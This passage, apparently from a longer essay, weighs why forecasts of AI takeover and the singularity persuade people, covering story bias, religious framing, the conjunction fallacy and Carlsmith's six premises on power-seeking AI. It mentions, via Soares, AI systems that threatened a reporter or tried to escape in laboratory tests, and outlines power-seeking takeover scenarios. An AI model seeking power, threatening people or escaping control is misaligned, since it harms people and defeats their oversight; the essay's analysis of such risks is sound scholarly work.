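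People who doubt that AI could kill everyone often ask for a clear story of how it would happen, but Nick Bostrom's work suggests that this is the wrong test. He observed that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, though this may be much likelier than a war against robots that people win. Most of the ways humanity could end might make poor stories or be impossible to follow. If so, the lack of a gripping plot doesn't show that we are safe. Lifland holds a similar view of his own scenario. He thinks that once misaligned machines run everything, the outcome hardly depends on the method, and his team wrote in a biological weapon as one specific possibility.

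People can sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner's confidence comes from the champion's record against other people, and no machine has ever taken over a civilisation. Someone who expects a catastrophe but can't describe it therefore has to rely on a general argument, such as the claim that most goals give a machine reasons to seek power.

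## The view that the attraction is aesthetic

Many critics suspect that the general arguments for brain emulation, the singularity and hostile AI win people over through aesthetic pull, the tendency to believe an idea because it is elegant, grand, dramatic or satisfying, whatever the evidence. This suspicion combines several claims that need different evidence. People may believe in one of these scenarios because it is simple, because it makes a good story, because it is enjoyable to think about, or because it fills the role of a religion.

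### Simplicity

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a mostly sceptical special report on the singularity. In it, Nordmann (2008) argued in *Singular Simplicity* that people arrive at the singularity by following one idea, exponential growth, to the end.

Nordmann denies that technology has been speeding up at all. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen much less, mainly the growth of information technology and the birth-control pill. Believers in acceleration point to a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He replies that the bend marks the spread of capitalism, and that new markets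 and a finer division of labour are not the same as better technology. Even Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it, which is no reason to expect the same curve in medicine or neuroscience.

One of his examples is again the forecast that brain–computer interfaces, which went from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, would match speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. He counts 40 bits as five letters, so speech at 150 five-letter words a minute comes to about 6,000 bits. If the devices gain another 38 bits a minute every four years, they reach 173 in 2020, or about 22 letters. If they become twenty times faster every four years, they overtake speech by 2013. Either could count as continuing at the same rate, and neither gives 2020. With only two data points, a forecaster who assumes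 that progress will continue at the same rate is also choosing the curve.

In the same special report, Steven Pinker said that picturing a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. He recalled the domed cities, commuter jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars that people imagined in his childhood, none of which arrived. He is right whenever a future that won't happen is as easy to picture as one that will, which is nearly always.

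One of Nordmann's readers found two real weaknesses in his essay. The reader began listing important changes since about 1957, expecting a short list, and ended up with dozens, including pacemakers, MRI scans, satellite navigation and email. The reader also pointed out that past acceleration would only be supporting evidence for a singularity, which could happen without it. I. J. Good's argument is about what happens once machines can design machines, and it could be sound even if technology had advanced slowly until then. The story of the grandmother is therefore a problem for Ray Kurzweil, who relies on historical curves, but not for Good's argument.

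A more general reply is that elegance has sometimes guided scientists well. In 1928 the physicist Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that he valued for its beauty. It implied the existence of antimatter, which an experimenter detected four years later. But Johannes Kepler was just as attracted to his idea that the five regular solids determine the distances between the planets, and it was wrong. In both cases, scientists could check the idea against measurements. Elegance is a decent guide to which ideas to test first, and it has worked best in physics, where every electron is like every other. It is less likely to help with forecasts about companies, governments and research programmes. Still, Moore's law held for decades after 1970, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss it then for being too simple.

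If simplicity is what persuades people, their credence should drop sharply when they see the same evidence with its complications, such as bottlenecks, rival curves and wide margins of error. Nordmann also suggests that experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own field but have to take other fields on trust, so that in large joint projects "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". If so, neuroscientists should doubt the neuroscience in a singularity forecast and AI researchers should doubt the AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, however, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. This hints at the opposite, but only weakly, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on it. A proper test would ask neuroscientists and AI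 researchers the same questions about both brains and AI.

### Drama

Nick Bostrom coined the term "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He asks us to suppose that our sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels, where most people hear most of what they hear about the future. Futures that make good stories would then feel familiar, and we would overestimate their probability. Anyone who suspects they have this bias should lower their credence in dramatic futures and raise it in dull ones. Bostrom offers no experiment to show that the bias exists, and he describes the research on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous.

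Bostrom thinks that correcting for this bias would shift probability towards the disasters that make the dullest stories, such as extinction without warning, which films rarely show. He thinks the correction might also raise the total probability of disaster, though sceptics might expect it to be a reason to worry less. In the same paper he says it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster (one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripples its potential) below 25%.

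Whether the total rises depends on which dull futures gain probability. Suppose a filmgoer assigns 10% to a robot war that people win, 2% to sudden extinction, and 88% to AI turning out to be one more ordinary technology. She decides that films have inflated the first figure fivefold, so she cuts it to 2% and has eight percentage points to reassign. Her credence in sudden extinction rises to 10% if she adds all eight points to it, but only to about 2.2% if she divides them in proportion to her other two credences. Hollywood rarely makes films about either sudden extinction or ordinary technologies, so the good-story bias gives her no reason to prefer one division to the other.

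Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Bostrom's point in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He reports that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Nobody who said this believed the films were true, but people treated *The Terminator* as a historical precedent. They would ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in the film, as if asking about a war in a distant country.

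Yudkowsky's main objection is that a novelist can't write "I don't know". He gives the example of a hero who boards an alien spacecraft with a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20% an iron crowbar and 45% a black discus. To make the story readable, the novelist has to choose one weapon and then settle every other detail, down to the colour of somebody's earrings. The reader then considers a very specific future that no evidence favours over the alternatives.

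He puts the cost of this in bits, where each bit halves a probability. Suppose the plot of *The Matrix* is a 100-bit claim, which makes its initial probability about 1 in $10^{30}$. Someone would need about 98 bits of evidence, each doubling the odds, before the claim deserved serious thought:

$$2^{-100} \times 2^{98} = 2^{-2}, \text{ or odds of 1 to 4}$$

Another seven bits of evidence would bring the odds to 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make a claim worth discussing, and a person who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has started the discussion without it.

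The best evidence in Yudkowsky's essay is a mistake he made himself. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, and cited a character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels who had such a link and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was defending a forecast with facts about a fictional character. Knowing about the fallacy is poor protection against it if even the person who named it could make this mistake.

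Both accounts of story bias therefore come from men who rate the dangers highly and who wanted people to set films aside and consider a different danger. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he expects something smarter than us and indifferent to us to find a quick, reliable way of killing us, not "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes" and a fight that would make a fun movie. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, bases a similar fear on how engineers make current systems. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow an AI instead of crafting it, so when one threatens a reporter or tries to escape in a laboratory test, nobody can find the line of code responsible. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker repeats his complaint that people project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That complaint fits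 the *Terminator* films well but hardly applies to Soares's argument.

The serious version differs from the film, but some of its appeal may still come from being a good story. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines that we ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example is short, ironic and easy to retell, and it resembles the old tale of the genie who grants wishes too literally. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky examined his own examples for good-story bias as closely as he examined Hollywood's.

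The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow suggested another way in which invention distorts forecasts. In Locus (2007), he drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people fill gaps in memory with whatever is in front of them. Someone asked about breakfast during a great lunch, for example, will probably say it was delicious. Doctorow thinks we fill gaps in our picture of the future with the present in the same way. Stories of AI takeover fit this fairly well. Bostrom imagined nanofactories when nanotechnology was fashionable, and "AI 2027" has American companies racing China. The stories keep the same ending even as their details change with the news, which could mean that the ending doesn't depend on the details or that the writers decided on it first.

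The claim about drama is the easiest to test. If it is right, people should rate a dramatic disaster as more likely than a dull one to which experts give the same probability. They should also rate a disaster as more likely after watching a film about it, and heavy readers of science fiction should give higher probabilities than other people who know as much about AI. Psychologists have run experiments on several of these predictions.

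### Intellectual pleasure

Some people who would never confuse a forecast with a film may still believe the forecast because they enjoy the argument for it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) is the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June.

Cegłowski sets out Bostrom's case in six premises: thinking minds exist, so they are possible; the brain is ordinary matter; nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself, whatever else it wanted. Most of these sound modest, but accepting all six soon leads to discussing the end of the world. To "vaccinate" his audience, he tells a parody about a robot built to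 be funny. It spends a weekend rewriting itself, and on Monday it tells the researchers a joke so funny that they die laughing, soon followed by everyone else.

Cegłowski also argues against the premises, with arguments of varying quality. He gives several examples to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee power or ambition. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s, and Cegłowski's cleverest roommate did little except play *World of Warcraft*. He adds that the world's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a chip. The island example is a good reminder that much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. The emu example is less reassuring, because people have driven many other species to extinction without trying. He also says that engineers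 who can't build a secure webcam won't manage to give a superintelligence safe values, but this helps the other side, because it is roughly what Yudkowsky fears. In 2016 he saw no way for a trained system to improve itself except by retraining on more data. That argument looks much weaker now that the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating their own research.

The more original half of the talk examines the people who hold these beliefs rather than their premises. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the inside view examines the visitors' reasons and may, after an hour, find them unanswerable. Someone who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the way the visitors speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thinks we should also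 take the outside view of AI alarm, and he dislikes what he sees, including vast imagined populations that make every present problem look trivial and rich men who think they are Batman. He also describes a culture in which outlandish ideas earn respect because holding them shows the courage to follow an argument to its conclusion.

He suspects that clever people are especially susceptible to this attraction because they can build long chains of abstract reasoning, enjoy doing so, and trust the result. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of 2016. He also cites Scott Alexander, who in his youth read several crank histories and found each one convincing until he read the next. Since they contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced.

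This is sound advice for anyone who has just met a brilliant argument on an unfamiliar subject. It is less useful for settling the question, because the answer depends on whom we compare the worriers to. Cegłowski's talk opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. From the outside, they too were clever, obsessive people discussing the end of the world. They took the inside view, calculated how nitrogen nuclei would react, and found that the test was safe. Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas our understanding of minds is at about the stage of alchemy. If so, we have little reason to be confident either way about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

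In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) offers a theory of how enjoyment could turn into belief. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so we need some signal that we have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that we often use the feeling of clarity, so we keep thinking while we are confused and stop when things seem clear. Real understanding produces this feeling when scattered facts fall into place, which is intensely pleasant, and again afterwards, when we can explain new things quickly and easily. A false system of ideas can produce both experiences, and may even do so better than a true one, because its makers can design it for satisfaction without having to get anything right, much as a restaurant can make tastier food if it ignores its customers' health. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, goes further and argues that such experiences can sometimes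 compel belief.

Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and official metrics. He quotes a believer in a flat Earth who says that life and the universe now feel "more manageable". None of his examples is about AI, but his theory is easy to apply to it. Once someone accepts that intelligence is the power to achieve goals and that the more intelligent side always wins, the rise of humans, the fate of the gorillas and the next century all seem to have one explanation. "p(doom)" may have some of the appeal of a metric, since it reduces a confused subject to a number that people can compare.

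Nguyen reports an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that trusting claims that are easy to process works well when most of the claims a person meets are true. That condition often holds in daily life, but it is doubtful for forecasts of technology, given how poorly Kahn and Wiener's list of "very likely" innovations did. Nguyen adds that false clarity lasts longest where errors are hard to see. Bridges built on a bad theory collapse, but a person can hold a bad theory of the year 2100 for life without seeing it fail.

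On this account, we would expect believers to stop inquiring early, but many of them haven't. The AI Futures Project paid a critic for finding its mistakes, and philosophers who take the danger seriously have criticized instrumental convergence in detail. A defender of Nguyen could answer that people may keep refining the details for years after they stop questioning the foundations. One test would be to ask believers to explain each step from "a machine can improve itself" to "everyone dies". If their confidence rests on a feeling of clarity, it should fall as they discover gaps in their explanations. The test would be equally informative for people who are sure that nothing will happen.

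If Cegłowski's claim about clever people is right, then among equally well-informed people, those who most enjoy abstract argument should have the highest credence in AI catastrophe, and their forecasts on other subjects should be no better than anyone else's. Superforecasters are a problem for the simple form of the claim, because they are clever, yet after months of argument in the 2022 tournament their median estimate of the chance of extinction was still far below the AI experts'. Perhaps the claim applies only to people who enjoy a long argument more than having their forecasts scored. His complaint that nobody can run experiments on AI risk no longer holds, since Soares's examples include behaviour that researchers have seen in tests.

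### Religious form

Cegłowski also calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". Believers can remain atheists because they expect to build God rather than find him already there. He lists four ways a superintelligence might make us immortal. It could keep our bodies young, scan our brains into a computer, reconstruct the dead from other people's memories and old records, or, if we already live in a simulation, persuade whoever runs it to restore us from a backup.

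The comparison is much older than his talk. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the belief that Jesus will sweep the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan used the phrase in the 2008 special report, where he concluded that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He also had a scientific argument, which IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* explains. He thinks that nobody is close to cracking the neural code, the rules by which brain activity carries information, and that each person's mind may be too individual to extract and move to another medium. If this is right, uploading is a long way off whatever its believers' motives, and calling it religious adds nothing to the argument. According to Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), Horgan admitted that he would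 love to believe in the singularity himself. He later called the movement a "cult" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*.

The most careful version of the comparison is by Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* compares popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world. God will soon intervene, defeat evil and set up a new kingdom, where the faithful will live for ever in glorified bodies. In the modern books, minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly, forget and die. Evolution will soon produce transcendently intelligent machines, and people will escape into cyberspace as software. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect the dead to be resurrected as simulations accurate enough to count as the original people. Both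 the ancient and the modern texts present history as certain to end well.

Geraci wants to explain why the books are popular and how they influence governments and funders, and he says his analysis holds whether or not their predictions are plausible. He also compares America with Japan, and this comparison could test his explanation. In Shinto, natural and man-made things alike can have spiritual power, and priests blessed some of Japan's first factory robots. A Japanese enthusiast can therefore welcome a robot as a companion in this world without needing to leave the body behind. If apocalyptic religion makes uploading attractive, belief in uploading should be most common where that religion has had the most influence, even among people who know the same amount about computers. Geraci's evidence from Japan comes from rituals, interviews and popular books, not from surveys about uploading,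 and he calls for much more research. Japan also differs from America in its industries and films, so a difference in belief could have other causes.

Other writers treat the resemblance to religion as a reason for disbelief. Cabinet (2017) argues that Kurzweil's vision overlaps almost exactly with that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, and that this undermines Kurzweil's attempt to present it as science. This doesn't follow. When the priest and physicist Georges Lemaître proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", some scientists distrusted the idea because it looked like the creation story in Genesis. Astronomers now accept that the universe expanded from a hot, dense state because they have detected the radiation left over from it. A resemblance to religion may explain why people welcome an idea before the evidence is in, but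 whether that should also lower our confidence in the idea is a separate question.

Calling something a religion can produce the feeling of clarity that Nguyen describes. The label explains the believers' urgency, jargon and requests for money, and it lets the critic avoid checking their arguments. The 2008 special report included a guide to well-known figures that labelled Bostrom a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. Bostrom complained that the same guide quoted him, correctly, as giving superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. Emotion can influence doubters too. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil's dates are much too early, admitted that emotion coloured his own view as much as Kurzweil's.

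The religious comparison also struggles to explain belief in hostile AI. A wish to escape death might lead someone to believe in uploading, but it can hardly lead them to believe that machines will kill everyone. Supporters of the comparison reply that apocalypses offer despair as well as hope, and Cegłowski says that a badly programmed AI plays the part of the Devil. But an explanation that fits paradise and extinction equally well doesn't predict which of them anyone will believe in.

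The explanation that forecasters are thinking wishfully about death yields a more specific prediction. In IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette accepts that machines will one day reproduce everything a brain does, including consciousness. He objects to the dates, which he finds "so conveniently short" that the forecasters can hope to live forever themselves. If he is right, forecasters should tend to choose dates just inside their own lifetimes, so older people should expect the singularity sooner. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, and Vinge, born in 1944, would have been about 86 at the end of his predicted range. These two cases are weak evidence, since critics quote them precisely because they fit. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston's team surveyed put human brain emulation at around 2125, when almost none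 of them will be alive to use it, so their forecasts don't fit the pattern.

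## Does a more coherent story have a higher probability?

People who write scenarios treat coherence as a reason to take a story seriously. People who suspect that such stories persuade through aesthetic appeal think coherence is a large part of what makes a weak forecast convincing. Probability theory settles some of this dispute, because making a story more coherent usually means adding claims to it, and adding a claim can never make the whole story more probable. But under certain conditions, the fact that a set of claims fit together does count in their favour. People can also misuse the rule about added detail to make almost any outcome look unlikely.

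### The cost of detail

The conjunction rule is the law that several claims together can never be more probable than any one of them:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

It holds because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens. To find the probability of a whole story, we multiply the probability of its first step by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a story about AI has eight steps, such as a company automating its research, a rival stealing the result and a government deciding not to intervene. If each step is 85% likely given the ones before it, a reader would be right to find each one believable, yet the probability of the whole story is only

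$$0.85^8 \approx 27\%$$

A ninth step that is just as likely lowers this to 23%. It may still make the story more convincing, for example by explaining why the government did nothing.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people break the rule. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, apparently because it sounded more like her. Doctors made the same mistake about a patient with a blood clot in the lungs. On average, 91% of them ranked a typical symptom together with a very untypical one as more probable than the untypical one alone.

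A causal link between the parts makes the error more common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age. In another study, students thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed him for any reason. A lawyer who guesses at a motive can therefore make a case more convincing but less probable.

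Their most relevant experiment was in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

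Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. But this also means that no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Perhaps those who read about Poland did not overrate the crisis, and the others underrated a suspension because they had not thought of what might cause it. The experiment doesn't show which average was closer to the truth.

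In either case, forecasters who learned something from the Polish scenario should have applied it to their estimate of a suspension too. Anyone who gives 0.47% to an invasion followed by a suspension has to give at least 0.47% to a suspension from any cause. Likewise, someone who finishes "AI 2027" thinking its plot has a 5% chance of happening should give at least 5% to AI taking over by some route. The conjunction rule implies only that a particular story of a catastrophe is no more probable than the catastrophe, so it can't be used to show that the catastrophe is improbable.

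### Unpacking an outcome

In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a broader explanation called support theory. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

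$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Listing the ways an event could happen usually makes people judge it more probable, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and their average answers added up to 73%. Unlike the invasion of Poland, these details did not narrow the event, so the two figures should have matched.

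Suppose a woman's support for an AI catastrophe is 1 and her support for everything else is 9, so she judges the catastrophe 10% likely. She then reads a list of routes to catastrophe, including engineered viruses, attacks on power grids and an accidental war, and her support for it doubles to 2. Her judged probability rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. If she also reads a list of ways things could go well and her support for everything else doubles to 18, her judged probability returns to 10%. A writer who details only one side can therefore shift readers' probabilities without offering evidence. Her original 10% may still have been too low, since the first list may have included real dangers she had forgotten.

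In extreme cases, people value part of a thing more than the whole. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a study of business students due to travel to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights and $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip. He suspects that people might similarly pay more to prevent one vivid kind of attack than for a defence against every kind.

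### When fitting together counts as evidence

Philosophers have asked more generally whether a coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true than a less coherent one. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it isn't, using a detective story. Olsson (2018) retells it in *Bayesian Epistemology*. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for murder, that several credible witnesses saw him commit it, and that another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. She adds two beliefs, that the twin exists and that Dunnit is guilty, which remove the conflict and make her beliefs more coherent. But she now has five beliefs instead of three, so by the conjunction rule they are less likely all to be true.

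Olsson replies that this leaves out where beliefs come from. A detective's new belief usually arrives with new evidence, which may raise the probability of her old beliefs enough to outweigh the drop from adding another claim. He and the philosopher Luc Bovens proved in 2002 that this can happen. In a simplified case, one witness reports that Dunnit drove away from the crime scene at high speed, a second that he owns the right type of gun, and a third that he deposited a large sum the next day.

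Suppose the detective starts out 10% confident that Dunnit is guilty. If he is guilty, all three reports are true, and if he is innocent, each has a 5% chance of being true by coincidence. The witnesses have not influenced one another, and each is four times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false. After the first two witnesses, the probability that both reports are true is 59%. After the third, the probability that all three are true is 82%. The longer story is more probable because the third report makes Dunnit's guilt more likely, which makes the other two more believable.

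This works only if the sources are independent and at least partly reliable. If the witnesses would have made the same reports whether or not the reports were true, the probability that the first two are true is 10.2%, and the probability that all three are true is 10.0%. The story is just as coherent as before, but adding the third part now only lowers its probability.

Even independent and partly reliable sources don't make coherence a dependable guide. Bovens and the philosopher Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson proved in a different way in 2005, that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is the more probable. An example shows the difficulty. Two witnesses separately describe a robber as a red-haired man in his forties with a blue leather jacket and green shoes. In another case, two witnesses agree only that the robber wore a blue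 leather jacket. One well-known measure, from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, compares how often two claims are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

If the detailed description fits one man in 1,000 and the vague one fits one in 10, the detailed pair scores 1,000 and the vague pair scores 10. But if each witness is again four times as likely to give a description when it is true as when it is false, the detailed description has a probability of only 1.6%, compared with 64% for the vague one. Detectives are still right to find agreement on an elaborate description striking, because in practice two people would rarely invent the same one separately. That extra confidence comes from knowing how witnesses make mistakes, which the coherence score leaves out.

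Other measures handle this example differently, and *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives only a partial ranking, in which some sets of claims are neither more nor less coherent than others. Despite the results, coherence still has some value as a rough guide. Olsson cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the established measures. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that in a standard case, greater coherence on some measures also makes the sources more likely to be reliable.

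The parts of a single author's scenario fit together because the author rewrote them until they did, and the author would have done so whether or not the future was going to turn out that way. Adding co-authors doesn't help much if they plan the plot together. Coherence would be better evidence if one group measured what AI systems can do, another tracked the price of computing power, and both independently found faster progress. Even then, it would mainly support a claim about the present, and the scenario's later events would still depend on extrapolation.

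In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton drew a related distinction between the likeliest explanation, which the evidence best supports, and the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely to be true but gives us almost no understanding. A conspiracy theory can be lovely, because it explains many apparently unrelated events by a single purpose, and still be very unlikely.

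Lipton thought scientists often use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and he defended the practice, though he recognised the objection that the world might not be as lovely as our explanations. His defence helps forecasters less than scientists, who can keep testing a lovely theory against new measurements. The law of accelerating progress behind Ray Kurzweil's forecasts is lovely because it connects the evolution of life with the price of computer chips, but there is no data yet from the years after 2026 for it to explain.

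### Several routes to one outcome

The conjunction rule applies when every step has to happen. If any one of several events would be enough, the outcome is at least as likely as the likeliest of them. With five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% probability, the chance that at least one leads there is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Yudkowsky cites research showing that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen (48% if they are independent). They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10% likely, will happen (52%). He considers human extinction a disjunctive event, meaning that any of several causes could bring it about, and remarks that disjunctions make for "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". A detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way as a detailed prophecy. If we are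 safe only because a treaty will be signed, every country will obey it, and a defence will be ready before it expires, our safety depends on all three happening.

Listing routes can also exaggerate a danger. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that assigning a moderate probability to each of many routes quickly produces a very large total. Routes also often share a requirement. If every route to catastrophe needs a superintelligent machine, and there is a 10% chance that anyone will build one, their combined probability can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are.

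### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

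Yudkowsky called this the multiple stage fallacy and identified three mistakes that usually contribute to it. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had gone well. They overlook ways of reaching the end without passing every stage. They also prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

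A calculation shows how much the failure to learn can matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 95% probability, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 45% probability. Seen from August 2015, each stage taken by itself then has a 50% chance of success, just as Silver thought. But the probability of passing all six is

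$$0.1 \times 0.95^6 + 0.9 \times 0.45^6 \approx 8\%$$

This is five times Silver's figure, because the same hidden strength would help at every stage. After four successes, Trump is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 68%, close to the markets' estimate. Multiplying the stages' probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and a world where they have may be very different from today's.

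Yudkowsky advised against reasoning in stages at all. He criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, for using it to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted more examples of how useful the method had been before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. The three mistakes Yudkowsky described are real, but one failed election forecast isn't enough evidence to give up the method.

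### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known estimate of this kind for hostile AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Nate Soares gave his own rough numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

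| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
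| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six premises | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith warned against relying on the exact result. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He noted that the product is a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. He also felt that the argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

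Soares objected that the format had largely determined the answer. Someone who wants to appear reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so six premises multiply to about 1.6% and three to about 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so this isn't an independent check.

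Judging by Soares's own figures, the format matters less than he thought. He gave a 77% chance of catastrophe using three premises and 69% using six. He took the gap as a sign that even he had fallen for the fallacy, but eight percentage points is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. Soares's estimate is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises together account for a factor of more than five. Splitting the argument into stages is useful because it shows that they disagree mainly about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and whether people could recover control after a disaster.

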